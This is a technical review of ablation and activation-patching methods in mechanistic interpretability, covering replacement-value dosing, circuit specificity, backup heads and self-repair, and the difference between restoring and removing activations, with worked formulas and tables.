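Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured how far a replacement moves an activation. They studied neurons that four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters use to judge statements true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. If a neuron has the value a on a statement and a′ on its partner, let m be the midpoint of the two and Δ = a′ − a. Replacing the neuron's value with v then amounts to a dose of

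λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its clean value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 5 on its false partner, so m is 4 and Δ is 2. Replacing the neuron's value with zero on the true statement gives a dose of +4, which makes the signal for "true" four times as strong instead of removing it. On the false statement the dose is −4, which pushes the neuron well past its value on the true one. Replacing the value with an average gives a dose near 0 overall, but pairs with a small Δ still receive large doses. With any of the usual methods, the data rather than the experimenter determines the dose.

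The choice of replacement value doesn't always change the conclusion. When *Beyond Importance* (2026) tested factual recall in GPT-2 small, the first MLP block ranked highest whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value from a paired prompt, although the sizes of the effects differed. The choice mattered much more in a keep-only test, in which researchers leave a proposed circuit alone and replace everything outside it. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros but in only 3% with values from other inputs. Zeros make the circuit look better than it is because they also remove components that suppress the right answer, so that answer's logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

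### Punctuation tokens in three models

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, removed entire token positions. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) to answer true, false or unknown to short logic problems, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" DeepSeek reached 93% accuracy and the other two 96%.

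They set the residual stream to zero at every full stop and question mark, one layer at a time. If accuracy collapsed, they called the punctuation necessary at that layer. They also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the punctuation and setting every other position to zero, and called the punctuation sufficient if accuracy stayed high. This is a stricter sense of "sufficient" than the one used for restoration, because nothing else from that layer is kept.

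In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient at five of the 12 layers. In DeepSeek, this was true only of the first layer, although punctuation was also sufficient at the last. In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient at layers 12, 15 and 17, but it was not both necessary and sufficient at any layer.

In separate tests of the two marks in GPT-2, the question mark was necessary and sufficient at layer 4 and at the last five layers. The full stops were necessary at layers 0 to 4 but not sufficient there. The question mark's result at the last layers is not very surprising, because the example prompt ends with its question mark and a GPT-type model forms its answer at the last token. The early dependence on full stops is more informative, because the way the model produces its answer does not require it.

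At layer 4, the model did well when only the question mark was left, but badly when only the full stops were set to zero, even though the question mark and all the words remained. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the remaining words dilute the question mark. To test this, they kept the question mark, set the full stops to zero, and kept one in 15 of the other tokens, then one in five, one in two and four in five. Accuracy fell as they kept more tokens.

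That pattern fits dilution, but replacing activations with zeros could also cause it. A layer with ordinary vectors at some positions and zeros at others is unlike anything that occurs in training, and some mixtures may disrupt the model more than others. Repeating the experiment with average activations instead of zeros would help distinguish the two explanations.

It is also uncertain why the results differ between models. Chauhan and colleagues speculate that small models with short context windows compress earlier text into punctuation. But the three models also differ in size, architecture and training data, and the researchers fine-tuned all of GPT-2's weights but only a small set of added weights in the others. The safest conclusion is that a causal map from GPT-2 can be wrong for another model on the same task.

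### Testing whether a circuit is specific to its task

A removal that ruins one task may ruin every other task too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested for this with six tasks, including two-digit addition and school science questions, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Li and Subramani ranked the parts of each model with EAP-IG and RelP, two methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of many interventions at once. They took the top 10% of parts for each of 1,000 prompts, and defined a task's circuit as the parts that recurred in at least half of its prompts. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and MLP blocks, and another from individual neurons inside the MLP blocks.

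Removing a large part of any network does some harm, so their necessity score includes a control:

necessity = (accuracy with a random set removed − accuracy with the circuit removed) / intact accuracy

The random set comes from outside the circuit and matches its size and mix of heads and MLP blocks. If a model scores 90% intact, 80% without the random set and 20% without the circuit, the necessity is (80 − 20)/90, or 0.67.

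The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from removing its own circuit, minus the average drop from removing each of the other five circuits. A gap near zero means removing another task's circuit lowers accuracy about as much, on average, as removing the task's own.

The table gives averages over all models and tasks. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Circuit made of | Ranking method | Necessity (zero) | Necessity (average) | Specificity gap (zero) | Specificity gap (average) |
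|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

With EAP-IG, the circuits of heads and MLP blocks were necessary but almost entirely unspecific. Their high necessity score warrants some caution. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks, so none remain for a random set with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits. Removing nearly every MLP block would ruin performance on almost any task, which largely explains the tiny specificity gap.

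The ranking method affected which parts a circuit contained more than the task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23.

They also removed the parts that belonged to one task's circuit but not to another's. Removing these parts usually harmed the other task as much as the one whose circuit they came from. Addition was the exception, as removing the parts specific to its circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

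Neuron circuits were much more specific, but they varied from prompt to prompt. With EAP-IG, the task's circuit covered a median of 3.9% of the neurons that ranked highly on a single prompt, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks.

On indirect object identification, removing the task's neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani then examined Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a large set of features, few of them active at a time. Removing the 256 features that most prompts shared left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which makes the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that determine the name differ between prompts. A circuit averaged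 over prompts can therefore miss activations that are necessary on individual prompts.

Zero and average replacement agreed closely in these experiments. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks, and of 0.86 (EAP-IG) and 0.80 (RelP) for neurons. Li and Janson found large differences between the two methods, but they removed one component at a time and compared the amount of damage. A correlation compares only the pattern of damage, and when dozens of components are removed at once, the model may fail whatever replaces them.

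### A small necessary core in a large sufficient set

Sufficient and necessary sets can differ greatly in size. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studies how models predict whether a sentence continues with a person or a thing. For example, a word like "doctor" is likely after "The victim was examined by the", while a word like "light" is more plausible after "The victim was blinded by the". The paper measures this difference as the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus that of several hundred nouns for things.

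They again used EAP-IG to look for important connections between components. Their faithfulness score is the recovery score used in patching, so 1 means the behaviour of the clean run and 0 that of the corrupted run. In every model, they had to restore more than a thousand connections to reach a faithfulness of 0.85. But when they replaced only the 20 highest-ranked connections in a clean run with their corrupted values, faithfulness fell below 0.1. As a control, they removed other sets of 20 from the top 200, including 100 random sets. The last column shows the lowest faithfulness that any of these control sets produced.

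| Model | Connections in the sufficient set | Faithfulness without the top 20 | Lowest faithfulness without 20 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.014 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.031 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.056 | 0.696 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.015 | 0.583 |

A village with a single bridge would show the same pattern. The bridge is necessary because closing it cuts the village off. But a delivery also needs roads all the way from the depot to the door, so the sufficient set is much larger.

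In these models, the bridge probably lies close to the input. One of the highest-ranked connections runs from the token embeddings into the first MLP block. The two prompts differ only in the verb, so any difference between them has to enter through the verb's embedding. Corrupting the main connections from there would keep later layers from using that information. Punzo and colleagues found that the first MLP block contributes little directly to the final choice between people and things, while later MLP blocks contribute much more. The 20 connections may therefore show where the information enters, which isn't necessarily where the model works out what kind of noun should follow.

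Punzo and colleagues also looked for a backup circuit by deleting the 20 connections and running the search again. The best new circuit reached a faithfulness of only 0.056. This is weaker evidence against a backup than it seems, because deleting the connections would also have removed any alternative route that starts with them. They acknowledge that a more widely distributed backup could exist.

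The necessary core also depends on how the task is defined. With both the sentences and the possible answers changed, the original circuits scored 5% to 52%, while the full models scored 84% to 94%.

### A grammatical circuit during training

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found that a very small set of activations was both largely necessary and largely sufficient for models to choose "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". They studied models from the Pythia family, whose developers saved copies throughout training.

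For the singular sentence, let G be the log-probability of "is" minus that of "are". They define:

necessity = (G − G with the circuit at its average) / G

sufficiency = (G − G with the circuit's values from the plural sentence) / (G − G on the plural sentence)

The sufficiency test is the same as restoration. It uses the singular sentence as the corrupted run and checks whether activations from the plural sentence restore "are".

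In the fully trained Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, their final circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. G was 3.48 in the intact model and 0.76 when the circuit's activations were set to their averages, so the necessity is 2.72/3.48, or 78%. When the circuit's activations were replaced with those from the plural sentence, G fell to −2.29, compared with −3.48 when the model processed that sentence normally. The sufficiency is 5.77/6.96, or 83%. Intervening on the same head and all the MLP neurons in the region they examined, about 6,000 times as many neurons, raised necessity only to 83% and sufficiency only to 88%. On ordinary sentences from Wikipedia, the small circuit's necessity was 73% and its sufficiency was 82%.

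The circuit is this small partly because Yao and colleagues restricted it to one route from subject to verb. They chose some of the neurons by hand, left out a second head that carries a weaker signal, and excluded the first MLP block at the subject because removing it damages the model generally. The first MLP block also appears in the animacy core and at the top of the rankings in *Beyond Importance*. Finding that a component is necessary for a particular task explains little about that task if the component matters for everything the model does.

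The training results show that a head may be necessary for only a short part of training. The 1-billion-parameter model's behaviour changed little, with accuracy of 99.0% by step 2,000 of 143,000 and 94.8% at the end, but its internal workings changed more. At step 2,000, two heads in layer 15 carried nearly all the information about number. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end. Ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model showed similar reorganisation. None of the 11 runs had the same top three heads at step 2,000 as at the end.

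Yao and colleagues also counted the top-ranked neurons at the subject needed for both scores to reach 50%. The number generally fell during the first half of training and then levelled off, but not smoothly. In the larger model it was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. In two runs of the smaller model, the number rose sharply when training became unstable.

### What removal can show

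When removing an activation breaks a behaviour, the output depended on the difference between the original value and its replacement. This does not prove that the activation carried information for the task, as the earlier example of the component that always wrote 10 shows. If the behaviour also breaks when the replacement is an average or optimal value, and removing random sets of the same size does much less harm, the damage is unlikely to come from the replacement itself.

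Removal can also make an important component look unimportant, and this error is harder to detect than the reverse. If two heads are redundant, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look unimportant. Removing both together would reveal their effect, but a better replacement value would not. In real models, other components can also change their output in response to a removal and hide its effect.

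Keep-only tests can show that a component is able to produce the behaviour, but they replace most of the model's activations, so their results are especially sensitive to the replacement value.

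## Why other components compensate after a removal

When researchers remove a component from a language model, components in later layers often change their own outputs, and the model's output degrades less than expected. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across this while working out how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification.

### The indirect object identification circuit

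A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary". A model can solve the task by listing the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. On 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced one attention head's output at a time with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits without passing through any other head. This measures the head's direct effect on the answer's score, which excludes any effect through later components. They then looked for the heads that feed those with large direct effects, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

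| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is repeated |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the last token and steer the name movers away from "John" |
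| Name mover | 3 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over from the name movers when those are removed |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. These heads pass on the position of the first "John" and, less importantly, which name is repeated. When Wang and colleagues reversed both pieces of information, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

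### Backup heads

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, replacing their outputs with averages from the three-name prompts. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then measured direct effects again with the three heads removed. Heads that had contributed little were now the main contributors, and the negative name movers lowered the score of "Mary" less than before. One of them, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), now raised it.

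They labelled eight of the newly important heads as backups, using a cutoff they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two mainly follow "John".

*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the three name movers raised the combined direct effect of the eight backups from 0.57 to 1.68, while the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. When the researchers also froze the backups at their values from the intact run, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the change in these heads was responsible for a good part of the recovery. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group separately.

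The same work includes a proof that tests on the intact model can miss a backup. A fully dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activations and the same gradients, and removing either one alone changes nothing. The remedy is to remove the name movers first and then see which heads have become more important. This method scored 0.94 at ranking the known backups above other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing heads one at a time from the intact model scored 0.60. When the researchers first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular rather than to damage in general.

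The model can also compensate using components outside the circuit's 26 heads. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model differently. In the worst case, the two resulting logit differences were 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, so that it learns to work without them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. The model had 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and followed the design of DeepMind's Chinchilla.

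One study used 1,209 factual prompts and removed whole attention or MLP layers at the last token by replacing their outputs with outputs from 15 other prompts. It compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred token with how far that logit fell after the layer was removed. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because later layers also lose whatever they took from the removed layer.

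*The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations* gives an example in which removing the attention layer at layer 18 made the attention layer at layer 20 contribute much more. The paper names this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. It also reports that late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the token the model favours, and that they lowered it less after a removal. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer with a direct effect of 1 would lower the logit by only about 0.3.

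The balance between the two responses changed with depth. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where a linear fit to the removed layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation across prompts. But almost all of the compensation there came from weaker suppression by MLP layers. The name "Hydra" fits this layer poorly because no other attention layer took over the removed layer's role.

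### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from selected prompts to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads. They define self-repair as the gap between the measured change and the change that the head's own loss would cause:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If no other component changed its output, removing the head would lower that logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

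"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair for many late attention heads in several model families. It tested each head on the 2% of tokens where that head had its largest direct effect. Self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, removing a helpful head even raised the correct answer's logit.

Part of the repair involves no other component at all. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that reflects the stream's overall size. A head that helps the right answer usually writes in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. If only this rescaling responds, then

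change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the expected loss of 0.5, even though no other head or neuron changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they stress that the figure is rough because they had to cap extreme values to compute it. Elsewhere they describe it as 30% of the self-repair, a different quantity, but their reported calculation supports only the first description. The effect also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in a small Pythia model, the stream shrank on 100% of the tokens examined when they used zeros and on 91% when they used values from other text.

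Another part of the self-repair comes from a few neurons in the last MLP layer, which act like the late MLPs in Chinchilla. Suppose an early component adds x to the answer's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Removing the early component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the self-repair is 0.7x. In more than 40% of cases in Llama-7B, a single one of the last layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of a removed head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda do not estimate these neurons' total share of self-repair, because slight changes to the experiment could easily have changed the figure. The outputs of many other neurons shift slightly in both directions, and these shifts largely cancel out. The neurons that repair the most differ between prompts. In the small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten strongest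 repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Ablation as a dose

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues proposed that the components that seem to compensate after a removal were already responding to the removed signal in the intact model. Their argument treats every removal as one point on the dose scale for true and false statements, where λ = +1 leaves a neuron's signal unchanged, 0 erases the difference between true and false, and −1 substitutes the signal from the opposite statement.

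An ordinary experiment compares only the intact run with the run after removal. A component that switches on when the signal disappears and one that responds in proportion to the signal can give the same results in both runs. Telling them apart requires also measuring their responses when the signal is only partly removed.

Ahmad and colleagues studied versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the true-or-false verdict. They set these core neurons to a series of doses and measured how much each later unit contributed to the right verdict. To do so, they replaced the unit's value with its value on the opposite statement, under the matching dose, and recorded how much of the verdict's logit margin disappeared. They propose that the contribution follows a straight line:

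E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core signal is absent, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to that signal. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, because it contributes less when the core signal is stronger, and a unit with a positive γ is a relay.

One neuron in Mistral's layer 31 has an own value of about −0.40 on true statements and a γ of about −0.40. By the formula, it contributes −0.80 in the intact model, −0.40 when the core signal is erased, and roughly zero when the signal is reversed. After erasure, the neuron still pushes against the correct verdict, but less strongly. A researcher might mistake this 0.40 rise in its contribution for repair, although the neuron does not replace the missing information.

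The study covered 81 later units, mostly single neurons, with some output channels and weight patterns from heads and MLPs. Of these, 68 counted as following the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays, because their γ was reliably different from zero. That test did not check whether the response was linear. The evidence for linearity comes from doses of +0.5 and −0.5, which Ahmad and colleagues measured after fitting the lines to the other three doses. The lines explained 91% of the variance at the new doses in Llama, 90% in Qwen, 80% in Gemma and 65% in Mistral.

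The predictions are good, but the new doses lie between the old ones, where any smooth curve would predict well. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the line's squared error. The responses are therefore smooth and slightly curved, which is still evidence against a sudden switch in most of these units.

The weights also suggest that the response is built into the network and doesn't arise from the removal. Units whose input weights line up more closely with the core neuron's output tend to have a larger γ, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the audited units. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because swapping a signal for its opposite need not shrink the residual stream the way deleting it does.

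The main evidence for this account comes from one task, with the answer read at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues chose the units by looking in the weights for those that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about components in general. The law also holds only between −1 and +1, the range spanned by the natural values of a statement and its opposite, and responses flatten out beyond it. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component with no response in the intact model could still activate after a removal, and their results do not rule this out.

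### Are the GPT-2 backups counterweights?

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the indirect object circuit, for which other researchers had already chosen the task and most of the heads. They dosed two of the name mover heads, 9.6 and 9.9, by swapping the two names in the prompt. Of the ten heads in layers 10 and 11 that could respond, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

One of the other three, the negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response, apparently because it receives the name movers' signal largely through head 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues fixed 10.7 along with the name movers, the response became nearly straight. The remaining two heads, 10.1 and 10.6, barely responded.

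The result fits head 10.7 best. Its γ is −0.89, seven times as strong as the next strongest. Head 10.7 lowers the score of whatever name the earlier heads have promoted, so it has less to suppress when those heads stop contributing. The result fits the eight original backups less well. Two of them are in layer 9, the same layer as the dosed heads, so they could not respond. Four of the other six followed the law, but their γ values add up to only −0.25. The remaining two, 10.1 and 10.6, did not respond, and they are among the four backups that most resemble name movers.

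The dose account is therefore weakest for the heads that look most like real substitutes. These heads didn't compensate in this experiment either, perhaps because the third name mover was still working.

Some of the evidence for backups is also less decisive than it looks. In the earlier example, a component adds x and a neuron subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the component lowers the total by 0.3x, and removing the neuron raises it by 0.7x, so the separate effects sum to an increase of 0.4x. Removing both lowers the total by 0.3x, which is worse than that sum even though there is no backup. Freezing the neuron at −0.7x while removing the component lowers the total by the full x, which makes the neuron look like a repairer. Both accounts therefore predict the joint damage and the freezing result in *Conditional Co-Ablation*.

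The later component's contribution after the removal is a better guide. If the component merely stops opposing the answer, its contribution can rise to zero but no higher. The GPT-2 backups went from 0.57 to 1.68, so they were supplying the answer after the removal. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads also copy names in other kinds of text. When the researchers gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups started copying names in this task too. They suggest that both groups of heads respond to the same cue, and that the name movers, which come earlier, usually copy the name and remove the cue.

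This would make the backups real substitutes that the name movers suppress in the intact model. It is compatible with a straight-line response, as long as a backup's own value is positive. The backups' contribution rose step by step as the researchers removed more of the name movers, which looks more like suppression lifting gradually than a switch. So the two accounts conflict less than their wording suggests. The law describes how a unit's contribution changes with the signal, while the sign of the unit's own value shows whether it can support the answer without that signal.

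### Both kinds of repair in one model

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of repair on the same task. They removed the heads that retrieve the right name and split the recovery into three parts: weaker suppression by the suppressing heads, the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and normalisation. When they removed the ten strongest retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, the total recovery was 0.97 logits. Suppressing heads supplied 0.32 of this and the other components 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. The 0.51 may include the effect of neurons that stopped opposing the answer, so it doesn't measure backups alone.

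They then compared Pythia models of different sizes, removing a direct effect of about 0.8 logits from each. To see what the later heads contributed, they repeated the removal with selected heads frozen at their values from the intact model. The table shows the loss in logit difference for four of the six models. A negative loss means the model did better than before the removal.

| Model | Direct effect removed | Loss, nothing frozen | Loss, backup heads frozen | Loss, backup and suppressing heads frozen |
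|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

Neither account explains the repair in every model, even on one task. In the two small models, most of the repair disappeared only when the suppressing heads were frozen along with the backups, as the standing-opposition account predicts. In the largest model, freezing the backups made more difference than also freezing the suppressing heads.

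In the four smaller of the six models, the preference for the right name rises above its final level partway through the layers, and later layers bring it back down. Gupta and colleagues suggest that suppressing heads may exist to correct this overshoot, which would explain why suppression is strong in small models. If so, repair after a removal is a side effect of ordinary error correction. The two larger models show no overshoot and have less suppression for a removal to release. Suppression and overshoot also tend to develop together during training, but no one has yet intervened on one to see whether the other changes.

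### When a component looks unnecessary

Pythia 410M's main retrieval heads appear unnecessary for this task if we look only at the model's output, but removing a similar contribution from Pythia 12B causes a loss of 0.58 logits. A harmless removal in a small model is therefore weak evidence that the equivalent heads are unnecessary in a larger one.

The two accounts also explain a small loss differently. If a backup has taken over, the removed component and the backup are both redundant rather than incidental, even if removing the backup alone changes nothing in the intact model.

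If a later component was already cancelling most of the contribution, no substitute exists. The small loss then accurately measures the removed component's net effect, while its direct effect overstates its importance. An engineer can rely on the measured loss when pruning the model, but a researcher studying how the intact model reached its answer also needs to know about the opposing component, which a single removal does not reveal.

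Freezing later components at their intact values shows how much of a removal's effect the repair has hidden, but it creates combinations of activations that never occur in normal use. In Pythia 2.8B, removing a direct effect of 0.89 logits with both groups of later components frozen caused a loss of 1.77 logits, about twice that effect.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that partial repair will seldom change which components rank highest in a search for circuits, because a few matter so much more than the rest. It can still misplace components near the cutoff. On a narrow task, the ranking can fail badly. Removing the three name mover heads, which write the answer, reduced GPT-2 small's logit difference by only 5%.

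## Why restoring and removing can give different answers

Suppose a model's output depends on two parts, A and B, which are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If the output is max(A, B), the larger of the two values, corruption lowers it from 1 to 0. Restoring A in the corrupted run gives max(1, 0) = 1, which fully recovers the clean output. Removing A from the clean run gives max(0, 1) = 1, which leaves the output unchanged.

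If the output is A × B, it also falls from 1 to 0, but the results of the two experiments are reversed. Restoring A gives 1 × 0 = 0 and recovers nothing, while removing A gives 0 × 1 = 0 and eliminates the output. Both experiments are valid, but they measure A's effect under different conditions, because B is 0 when a researcher restores A and 1 when they remove it.

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish between OR and AND structures. In an OR structure, either part is enough to produce the output, as with redundant heads that work in parallel. In an AND structure, the output needs both parts, as when a later head relies on what an earlier head wrote. Restoring one part at a time identifies both parts of an OR structure but neither part of an AND structure, and removing one part at a time does the opposite.

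Restoring activations can also reveal less of a circuit than removing them does. In the "Nobel Peace" example, restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the attention head and from "Peace" to the MLP unit is enough to bring back "Prize". A researcher who instead corrupts everything else in a clean run must also leave the connection from the head to the unit intact. Restored activations only have to form a cross-section of the circuit, because the model recomputes everything after them.

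### Splitting the effect of a removal

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a formula for the gap between the two experiments. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt, M the component under study and Y the measured output, such as the logit difference. Four runs are needed. Y(a) and Y(a′) are the results of the ordinary clean and corrupted runs. Y(a′, M(a)) is the corrupted run with M restored, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the clean run with M replaced by its corrupted value. Then

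PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

Restoring measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), and removing measures the natural indirect effect (NIE). Their difference is the interaction (INT), so NIE = PIE + INT. A positive INT means that M affects the output more when the rest of the model is in its clean state.

| Output | PIE of A (restoring) | NIE of A (removing) | INT |
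|---|---|---|---|
| max(A, B) | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| A × B | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 |
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 |

The same four runs show how much of the total effect of corruption the separate parts explain. With max(A, B), restoring A recovers the whole output, and so does restoring everything except A. The two recoveries add up to 2, although only 1 was lost, so the INT of −1 corrects for the double counting. With A × B, both recoveries are 0, so the interaction accounts for the whole effect.

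Researchers use these names differently. Judea Pearl, who defined the natural indirect effect in 2001, used the term for the quantity that restoring measures. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention, in which PIE refers to restoring and NIE to removing, and the rest of this discussion does the same. Under this convention, the "indirect effects" that Meng and colleagues traced in GPT-2 XL are PIEs.

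### The path around every component

In a transformer, information can bypass any component. When a researcher patches an attention head, for example, the residual stream and the other heads in the same layer still carry the original input past it. Later layers receive the patched output mixed with this unpatched information. If they respond nonlinearly to the mixture, no experiment will let the researcher attribute the whole result to either the head or the bypass alone.

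Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on how large the interaction can be. Let δM be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δB the change in its bypass, and Ψ the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the measured output. Then

|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ × ‖δB‖ × (maximum curvature of Ψ)

The curvature is the size of Ψ's second derivatives, which describe how quickly its slope changes. The maximum is taken over the region between the four runs' values of the stream. For A × B, both changes and the curvature are 1, so the limit is 1, and INT reaches it. If a milder corruption lowers A and B only to 0.5, INT becomes 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25, so halving both changes cuts the interaction to a quarter. The PIE is now 0.25 and the NIE 0.5, so restoring A is informative even though the structure is still an AND.

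The interaction is zero if the corruption leaves either the component or its bypass unchanged. It is also zero if their effects add, as they do when Ψ is linear apart from a constant.

Additive effects are common in models compiled with Tracr, a tool that translates short programs into transformer weights. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only when an operation combines the patched variable with something else that the corruption changed, such as when it compares two counts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 such programs. In 99 of them, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. Researchers who test their methods on compiled models therefore see much less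 interaction than they would in ordinary language models.

### How far the rankings diverge

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of several models by PIE and again by NIE to see whether the interaction matters in practice. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that restoring and removing give the same order.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
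| Indirect object, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Restoring and removing agreed most closely when the clean and corrupted prompts were nearly identical. In the number-agreement task, the prompts differ in one word, which is singular in one and plural in the other. In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32, and the corrupted prompt has 01 in place of 32. The results also fit an earlier finding by Vig and colleagues that the two effects were about equal when they changed a single pronoun.

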